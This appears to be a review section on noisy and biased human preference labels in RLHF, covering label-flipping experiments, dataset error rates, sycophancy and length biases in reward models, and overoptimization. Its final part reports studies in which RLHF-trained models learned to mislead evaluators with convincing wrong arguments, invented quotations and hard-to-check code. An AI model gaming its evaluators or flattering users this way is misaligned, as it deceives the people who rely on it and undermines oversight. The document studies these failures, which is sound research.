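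Real hurried annotators may be even harder to detect, because they probably judge most pairs correctly and fail only on those that need checking. A single trust value for such an annotator would be positive, so the model would count their labels as evidence even on the pairs they get wrong. A single value also would not capture changes within one person, such as those that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect from prolonged strain. More flexible models let an annotator's error rate vary with the item, but Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the errors are then very hard to separate from the truth without further assumptions, such as that these errors are rare. Annotators who all consult the same chatbot would also break the assumption that errors are independent.

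Another approach is to model a suspected bias explicitly. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, in which features that should be irrelevant, such as an answer's position on the screen, explain some of the annotators' choices. This suits screen position, which has nothing to do with quality. Agreement with the user is harder to handle this way because users are often right, and a model that discounted all agreement would also penalise answers that confirm a true belief.

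Preference labels are also difficult data for these methods. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that learns one expertise value per annotator while training a language model. The method ranked simulated annotators correctly in every test, but on a task with two options it estimated even the reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28, when the true value was 0.9. Public datasets may also lack the records these methods need. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) treated each position in the list of ratings as a separate annotator. This still improved results, but it's unclear whose reliability the method estimated.

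In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) takes a position between these two camps. Gaikwad assumes that feedback is biased only on some prompts and that the developer doesn't know which. Gaikwad calculates that a tool for flagging those prompts would be enough, because the developer could concentrate the labelling there. But the proof treats each label as a record of whether the annotator chose the truly better answer, whereas a real label records only which answer the annotator chose. Real labels would look the same if the better answer and the direction of the bias were both switched, so the developer would also need some trusted judgements on the flagged prompts.

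A few test pairs might be enough to tell hurried annotators from careful ones. Suppose a developer gives each annotator ten pairs like the one in the example, with known correct answers, and requires at least six right. Fewer than 1% of the hurried annotators would pass, and fewer than 1% of the careful ones would fail. The test pairs would have to contain the same trap, though, since hurried annotators could easily pass a test of gibberish and obvious mistakes.

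## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Nobody knows for certain which real preference labels are wrong, so it is hard to measure how much damage the wrong ones do. Researchers get around this by treating the scores of a large reward model, usually called the gold scorer, as the truth and using them to label pairs of answers, so that every correct label is known. They then reverse a chosen share of the labels, train a smaller model on the result, and use the gold scorer to rate what the smaller model writes. Only the reversed labels differ between runs, so they should account for any consistent difference in the ratings.

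### A small language model with up to half its labels wrong

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind at Google. They used a gold scorer with 11 billion parameters and trained a model with 770 million, tiny by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply as a helpful assistant. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold scorer, corrupted the labels, and used the result for DPO. They measured success by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold scorer scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement on this measure.

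They corrupted the labels in three ways:

- Random noise gives every label the same chance of being reversed.
- Stochastic noise picks the better answer with probability σ((*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>)/γ), where *r*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>l</sub> are the gold scores of the better and the worse answer, and a higher γ means more errors.
- Gaussian noise adds a separate, normally distributed error to each gold score and picks whichever answer then scores higher.

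Most of the wrong labels in the stochastic and Gaussian versions are on pairs with close scores. In the summarising task, a γ of 0.9 made 20% of labels wrong overall. At that setting, the worse answer is labelled as better 25% of the time when the two are one point apart, but only 3% of the time when they are three points apart. Random noise at the same overall rate would reverse 20% of the labels in both cases.

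In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%. Losses of 20 to 30 points came above 40% noise, so the abstract's warning that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points applies only at the high end of the range. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting point more often than not. At 50%, where the labels were random, training made the model worse.

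The theory of random flips predicts a curve of roughly this shape. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

The three kinds of noise did similar damage at equal rates, and Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that only the rate of noise matters, not its type. But in all three, when noise is below 50%, the better answer in any pair always has more than an even chance of being chosen, so a majority vote among enough annotators would get every pair right. None of the three reproduces the errors of the hurried annotators who mostly agree on the wrong answer.

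### How noisy published datasets are

To show which part of the curve matters in practice, Gao, Alon and Metzler collected noise rates from earlier papers.

| Who or what judged | Dataset | Share of labels counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| LLM judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| LLM judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| LLM judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| LLM judges | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | about 28–30% |
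| LLM judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

These rates measure disagreement with a reference, which is mostly other people's judgements and so contains errors too. If both sides err independently and equally often, disagreement of 20–40% means each is wrong on 11–28% of pairs, the range where Gao, Alon and Metzler found fairly small losses.

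### Filtering helped, but only against some errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried to limit the damage. They strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network that training switches off at random to prevent memorisation, clearly hurt results.

Filtering worked better. They calculated a confidence level for each pair from the difference between its two gold scores, and trained only on pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 80%, which keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least 1.39 points, removed more than half of the data but consistently improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise. With the γ of 0.9 from the summarising task, stochastic noise reverses at most 18% of the remaining pairs, compared with nearly half of the closest pairs. A threshold of 99% left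 too little data and made results worse.

The filter didn't help against random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It apparently used only the gap between the two scores, because checking the labels against the gold scores would have revealed every reversed label. The confidence values also came from the gold scorer, so a real developer couldn't copy this test exactly and would have to estimate confidence from a model trained on the noisy labels.

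### Reward models that still pick the winner, but less firmly

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and measured how often the models picked the preferred answer in unseen pairs. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, and Shen and colleagues call the datasets extremely noise invariant.

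The share of accuracy a reward model keeps understates the damage, because guessing is already right half the time. If a model reaches 70% accuracy on the original labels, keeping 95% of that leaves it at 66.5%, a modest loss. Keeping 79% leaves it at about 55%, which is a loss of roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The 79% result came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whose labels probably included many errors before any were flipped. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels are wrong. If a quarter are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random corrects some errors but leaves 40% wrong. This would put the dataset near the steep part of Gao, Alon and Metzler's curve.

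As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities also moved closer to 50%, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. The models mostly still ranked the right answer first, but by a smaller margin, as theory predicts for random flips. Shen and colleagues didn't train any policies to see how much this matters.

### Clear preferences survive more noise than subtle ones

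Im and Li studied why some data tolerates more noise. They picture each prompt as a point in the model's internal representation, with one cluster of prompts where the first response is right and another where the second is. If the clusters are tight and far apart, a few wrong labels barely move the boundary that training draws between them. For a simplified model, they prove that the error on new examples stays close to zero as long as the noise rate *e* satisfies

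$$e \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of labels, *c* measures how tight the clusters are, and *C* is a constant. With enough labels, the tolerable rate approaches 50%. With loose clusters, "enough" can be a great many. Im and Li's simulations used values of *c* from 2 down to 1/8. Going from the highest to the lowest makes the subtracted term 8.5 times as large, and a developer would need over 70 times as many labels to make up for it.

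They then trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods, on statements that express particular attitudes. One set was about willingness to make "acausal trades" (a kind of cooperation without communication). The models represented these statements as two well-separated clusters, and accuracy held up until the noise was high. For a set about wanting to remove safety precautions, the clusters were closer together and accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. An 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters best and was the most robust to noise, while the 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both.

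These tests measured whether a model prefers the right response out of two, not how well it writes. Still, they suggest that an average noise rate can be misleading. A 20% rate of wrong labels might hardly affect a chatbot learning to avoid insults but badly affect one learning to spot a subtle error in a medical answer.

### Robots that struggle with 10% wrong labels

Robotics researchers often cite a much lower limit. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a simulated teacher compared short clips of simulated robots learning to walk or press a button. Two leading training methods did fairly well with correct labels but often performed poorly when the teacher reversed 10% of its choices. Label smoothing, which trains the reward model to assign each label a probability below 100%, did not help.

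This teacher gets obvious pairs wrong as often as close ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that no reward function can explain these mistakes, and contrasts this teacher with one who errs mainly on close pairs.

When some labels are wrong, performance depends heavily on how many labels there are. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that discards or reverses suspicious labels. With 500 labels, a simulated walker trained this way scored 909 out of 1,000 when 10% of the labels were wrong, but 493 when 30% were. Doubling the number of labels, with 30% still wrong, raised the score to 741. On a button-pressing task, going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels raised the success rate from 39% to 80%.

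They also tried real annotators, five students who knew nothing about robotics and were told only that the robot should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices conflicted with a reward function written by experts, yet a robot trained on 100 of their labels with the new method learned to do consecutive backflips. Perhaps many of these conflicts were over clips of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm.

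Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this idea in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by making errors depend on what the clips show. Using Cheng and colleagues' method, they compared eight error patterns with random flips on three simulated robots. At 10% noise, the patterned errors gave worse results than random flips in 20 of the 24 comparisons. At 20% noise, they did so in only 11, and results varied widely between the five runs of each experiment.

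In one test, a small AI model that can interpret images labelled pictures of a cart balancing a pole and got 46% wrong. The learner still did far better than with random flips at the same rate (a score of −201 against −2,237, where higher is better), because most of the errors involved nearly identical pictures. In another test, the researchers reversed every label on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model to separate. With 40% of labels reversed, a simulated running robot scored 2, against 309 with random flips. At 30%, however, a walking robot did better with the patterned errors than with random flips, so patterned errors aren't always worse.

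### What noise does under strong optimization

A trained policy can fail even if every label is right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold scorer with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs without any errors, and trained smaller reward models on them. As they optimized a policy against these reward models, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller models' own scores kept going up. This is called overoptimization. For best-of-*N* selection, the gold score followed the curve

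$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and declines from there. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the decline.

They also worked out what purely random errors in the scores would do. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Then only part of any apparent improvement is real:

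$$\text{real share} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above the mean has an expected true quality one point above the mean. Stronger optimization would still improve answers, but more slowly, so such errors can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving towards kinds of answer that the reward model had never seen.

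In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly available models and reversed 25% of the labels. They chose this figure because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time. If two annotators err independently, however, that rate of disagreement implies that each gets only about 15% of labels wrong. They compared a single reward model with an ensemble of five trained on the same labels from different random starting settings. One method of combining the five scores for an answer was to take the lowest, and another was to subtract a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average.

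For best-of-*N* selection, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores no longer prevented overoptimization, but the two more cautious methods still did. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the decline, which noticeably reduced performance. The cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01.

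The five reward models disagreed much more when the labels were noisy. This suggests that each had learned different accidental errors, which a policy could exploit if it were trained against only one model. However, an ensemble would be a poor defence against bias that all the models share. If the labels consistently favoured confident answers, all five models would learn to favour them, and their agreement would make the scores look trustworthy.

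### Why some experiments find training fragile

Much of the disagreement comes from how much the learner has to get from the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler's model could already write a summary, and it may have learned from several hundred thousand pairs. A simulated robot may have only 500 labels to learn its task from. Its mistakes also compound, because a bad reward model leads to bad movements, and the next round of labels uses clips of those movements.

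The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy and win rate depend only on which answer ranks higher and can stay high while the differences between scores shrink. The experiments also differ in how strongly they optimize. Gao, Alon and Metzler used a fairly heavy penalty weight of 0.5 in DPO, whereas Coste and colleagues used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to a prompt, so even rare scoring errors could determine the result.

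The largest language model trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to today's largest models. Larger models were more robust in Im and Li's tests, but in Shen and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter base model lost a larger share of its accuracy than the smaller ones on all four datasets.

### Errors that the gold scorer can't see

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, sometimes with more flips on close pairs. Real annotators can also be biased in one direction. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in exactly half of all pairs. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, longer answers still win half the time, so the labels don't train the reward model to favour length. If the same 20% are wrong because annotators choose the longer answer when the shorter one is better, longer answers win 70% of comparisons, which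 corresponds to a score advantage of 0.85 for the longer answer. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training would multiply the odds of a long answer by more than five.

The gold scorer has a similar limitation. In all three language-model experiments that used one, the scorer was trained on human preference labels. If those annotators liked hedging or flattery, the "clean" labels already contain that bias, and the gold scorer rewards the trained model for reproducing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what people want. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold scorer trained on the judgements of people watching that hand would have scored it as a success.

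## Tests of reward models trained on real annotations

Researchers can study the effect of random errors by flipping labels, but real annotators also make some of the same mistakes as each other. To find these shared mistakes, researchers test reward models trained on unaltered human labels, comparing the models' scores with another judge's choices, a benchmark, or known answers to questions.

### Who labelled HH-RLHF

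Many of these tests use HH-RLHF, the dataset that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset has about 161,000 training pairs and that more than 156 AI models have been trained or fine-tuned on it.

Annotators started chats on any topic, and Anthropic's model gave two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness part of the dataset, annotators picked the more helpful answer, and the chat continued from it. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

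About 80% of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, and most of the rest came from the freelance platform Upwork. When Anthropic first reviewed its Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. With so few workers, one person's habits can affect thousands of labels and don't average out as they would in a large crowd.

Anthropic let the annotators decide what "helpful" meant. It hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller, more carefully checked one. The labels were useful, since RLHF improved the larger models' results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

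### Relabelling the data with GPT-4

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose between the two answers in about 76,000 of the training pairs, four times per pair. They accepted its choice if it picked the same answer at least three times.

| Result | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 chose the same answer as the annotator | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 chose the other answer | 20,938 | 27.5% |
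| GPT-4 split two to two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| The annotator's choice was toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| The two answers were identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| One answer was empty | 54 | 0.1% |

In one of the toxic pairs, the preferred answer included "I think you need to get a new mom." A developer shouldn't reward that answer, but the annotator may still have compared the two correctly if the other was worse, because annotators were asked to choose even when both were bad. Obi and colleagues read 6,501 examples from the dataset and also found unethical answers among the preferred ones.

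The 27.5% isn't an error rate, because GPT-4 makes mistakes too and many pairs are close. Liu and colleagues' counts for the helpfulness test sets suggest that closeness matters. GPT-4 chose the answer the annotators had rejected in 23% of pairs from Anthropic's earliest model, 30% of pairs where a reward model had already picked the better answers, and 42% of pairs from later models trained with RLHF. The answers probably got better and harder to tell apart. More careless annotation is a less likely explanation, because Anthropic thought the annotators' quality had probably improved over time.

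Liu and colleagues kept the first two groups in the table and removed the last four, apparently using GPT-4's choice as the label. They then tested ten reward models on the cleaned test sets. On the mixed set, accuracy ranged from 46% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B, compared with 50% for guessing. But Wang and colleagues list Starling-34B among the models trained on data generated with GPT-4, so part of its lead may come from sharing GPT-4's preferences. Beaver-7B got only 25% right on one of the helpfulness sets. Random errors can't explain accuracy that low, since reversing all its choices would give 75%. The result suggests that its scores measure something other than helpfulness.

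### Better labels or better answers?

Newer datasets can produce much better reward models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison in which Nvidia trained the same language model, Llama 3 70B, on four datasets, and they attribute the differences in results to data quality. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer counts as correct.

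| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 94.4% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| Open Assistant | 91.3% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| HelpSteer | 93.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 66.5% |

The Chat pairs contrast a good answer with a bad one, and all four reward models did well on them. Chat-Hard contrasts a very good answer with a merely good one, and only the model trained on HelpSteer2 did much better than guessing. Prior Sets consists of test data from older datasets, including Anthropic's, and the HelpSteer2 model scored lowest of the four on it. Wang and colleagues consider that category unfair and suspect errors in its labels, but the result also shows that accuracy depends on whose choices count as correct.

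HelpSteer2 has more carefully checked labels than HelpSteer, with at least three annotators per answer instead of one, but its prompts and answers also differ. Most of its prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, while HelpSteer's came from business tasks with long documents attached. Its answers come mostly from newer models and are three times as long on average. Nearly all of them are coherent, so annotators had to look for subtler differences, which Chat-Hard also tests.

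The scoring method may have helped too. The HelpSteer2 model predicts five ratings, such as correctness and verbosity, and Nvidia searched for the weights that combined them best. The chosen weights subtract points for verbosity. HH-RLHF records only which answer won, so a model trained on it has no separate ratings to combine.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* makes this explanation less likely. For that paper, annotators compared the HelpSteer2 answers directly, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their choices also reached 80.3% on Chat-Hard without using any weights. However, it started from a newer model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 70.2% without any of this training, so the labels don't account for all of the 80.3%.

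Another result suggests that careless crowdworkers aren't the only cause of poor scores. Shen and colleagues trained two reward models from a smaller model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on HH-RLHF and the other on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. Both scored below 55% on Chat-Hard.

These comparisons show that HelpSteer2 is a better training set for this test, but not how many of the 20 or so extra points come from careful annotation, because none of the comparisons changes the quality of the labels while keeping the prompts and answers the same. Training a model on the same pairs with a single, unfiltered rating for each answer could show how much careful annotation contributes.

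### Agreement with the user

A reward model can have respectable accuracy and still favour the wrong qualities. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such qualities in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model to the annotators' choices:

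$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer *A* has more of feature *i*, −1 if *B* does, and 0 if neither does. The fitted weight α<sub>i</sub> measures the feature's effect when the other features are equal. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model (72%).

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, but the amplification theorem implies that strong optimization can turn a small advantage into a large one. For example, a 56 to 44 preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that gap would multiply an answer's odds by about 11.

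The annotators in HH-RLHF judged answers to their own messages, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs often matched the annotator's. That could explain the whole effect. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested people who had not written the prompts. For each of 266 misconceptions, they produced a convincing answer that endorsed it and a truthful answer that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

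The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on HH-RLHF, showed a similar pattern. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above the truthful explanation 45% of the time. It scored the false answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but that comparison also favours the more detailed answer.

When this reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often than unselected ones. However, some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was trained against it with reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so preference labels can't be the only source.

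*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds a weaker preference for validating answers than the early results might suggest. It examines three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

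### Length and confidence

Length can be mistaken for quality even more easily than agreement can. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies on three datasets. After reinforcement learning on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. To separate the effect of longer answers from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

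They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. The last two columns give the resulting models' win rates against the starting model, according to simulated judges.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 2% | 58% | 56% |
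| Stack | Votes on a question-and-answer site | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated judges were language models and may favour long answers, so the win rates don't prove that the longer answers were better. The reward models' accuracy is more informative. The model trained on WebGPT picked the annotators' choice 61.5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 52.6% when Singhal and colleagues balanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers. The reward model had apparently learned little from these annotators except that longer answers tend to win. The other two datasets didn't use hired annotators, so a reward for length doesn't necessarily indicate cheap labour.

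A confident tone can lead annotators to miss errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex a model's answers were. Assertiveness affected how annotators marked errors, and they preferred the more assertive answers. They also gave too little weight to factual mistakes in their overall preferences. The paper has only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

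Anthropic's own reward models strongly preferred a fluent but false answer about US presidential elections to one that admitted not knowing. The false answer gave the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's staff had written both answers, and the reward models had been trained only on model-written ones, so the error may be partly due to unfamiliar text.

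### What newer reward models get wrong

These findings date from 2022 and 2023, and later reward models have improved unevenly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, DeBERTa, and four recent ones at or near the top of a newer version of RewardBench. To test agreement with the user, they took only questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user.

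| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The recent models distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, which DeBERTa hardly does, but even the best gave up a correct answer about a quarter of the time. The three Skywork models differ widely despite the same kind of training, so the underlying language model must matter as well as the preference data.

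All five reward models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Between two wrong answers, they preferred the one stated without doubt. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much.

The bias towards length has sometimes reversed. Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477. DeBERTa then chose them over wrong solutions more often, but several recent models chose them less often. These models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. A reward model can reasonably give a correct solution a lower score for padding, but it should still score it above a wrong one.

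Fein and colleagues could remove some of these biases without retraining. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, **h**. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction **p**. Subtracting the part of **h** that lies along this direction gives

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

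and the reward model scores that instead. This reduced the penalty on doubt, and the same method reduced the length bias, while average accuracy on the benchmark fell by less than one percentage point. It worked badly for agreement, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. A reward model needs to know whether the user is right, and no single direction contains that.

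Fein and colleagues studied finished reward models and mostly used questions with known answers, so the biases can't be traced to particular annotators. They also didn't train any policies.

### Does higher accuracy give a better policy?

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot. Liu and colleagues tested the connection by training the same policy, Alpaca-7B, against each of four reward models of about equal size. Human judges then compared each resulting model's answers with the preferred answers in the cleaned dataset.

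| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy won | Tied | Policy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Both measures give the same order, but the gaps differ in size. Ziya and Pythia are two points apart in accuracy, while their policies' win rates differ by 22 points. Another six points of accuracy reduced losses but did not increase wins. On one set of helpfulness prompts, the automatic evaluation rated Pythia's policy above Starling's. The judges were three postgraduates who were paid 5 cents per comparison and expected to spend 20 seconds on each, so their labels were also cheap.

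Liu and colleagues also found that DPO gave better results on the cleaned data than on the original data. However, the grader, Starling-34B, was trained on GPT-4's preferences, which also shaped the cleaned labels. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a shift towards GPT-4's preferences.

Nvidia's results with HelpSteer2 are less encouraging. Its Llama 3 70B reward model was 88.8% accurate overall on RewardBench, but reinforcement learning against it barely changed a policy that was already good. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, and the gains on two other tests of helpfulness were within the margin of error. The TruthfulQA score fell from 60.3% to 56.3% with reinforcement learning but rose to 63.2% with DPO on the HelpSteer2 pairs, so the same labels can make a model more or less truthful depending on the training method.

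The connection is weak partly because accuracy counts mistakes on a fixed set of pairs, while training searches for the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a reward model gives its top score to a kind of bad answer that the policy writes once in a thousand times. Such answers would appear in only about 0.2% of random pairs, so they would barely lower accuracy. But if the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, it will pick one of these bad answers 63% of the time.

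To test whether a policy would exploit errors in its reward model, Anthropic split its labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when the policy began to exploit quirks that only the first reward model had learned. Like an ensemble of reward models, this check can catch random errors but not a bias that the annotators share.

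Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when developers remove one bias, such as a preference for length, training can shift towards a related one. They prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a switch to another bias can look identical in tests on a fixed set of answers, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to check for several biases at once in the answers that the newly trained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases, and none reported such a check.

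## Experiments that train models on fallible evaluators

A biased reward model does harm if a policy learns to exploit it and people fail to notice. To test for this, researchers train a policy against an imperfect judge, then compare how often the policy's answers are approved with how often they are correct. This requires tasks whose answers can be checked, such as reading-comprehension questions with known answers or programming problems where the code can be run.

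### Optimizing for what looks correct

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *c*. An evaluator approves a share *t* of its correct answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, known as the false positive rate. The overall approval rate is

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Training a model for approval can raise its approval rate by making its answers correct more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. Suppose the model is right half the time, and the evaluator approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Raising correctness from 50% to 60% adds four points of approval, while making wrong answers convincing enough that the evaluator approves 50% of them adds five. An evaluator who can't tell right from wrong approves both at the same rate, so more correct answers don't raise approval.

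### A test with human evaluators

The best-known experiment comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained another to write Python programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all of a benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The rewards came from three sources:

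- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments, made without a time limit.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts.
- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and this rule was meant to imitate them.

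New evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had dismissed ten candidates from each group after a practice phase, for faults such as agreeing blindly with the model or submitting text that looked like ChatGPT's.

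Question evaluators were well paid, earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they used the full three minutes allowed. But the average passage had about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
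| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The model's correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance after RLHF. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes for both versions of the model and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. The figures for wrong answers cover only the roughly 100 of 250 items in each task that both versions got wrong.

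After RLHF, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented quotations. Generated programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program generated for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3%, but it was easier to read and the evaluator quickly found the error.

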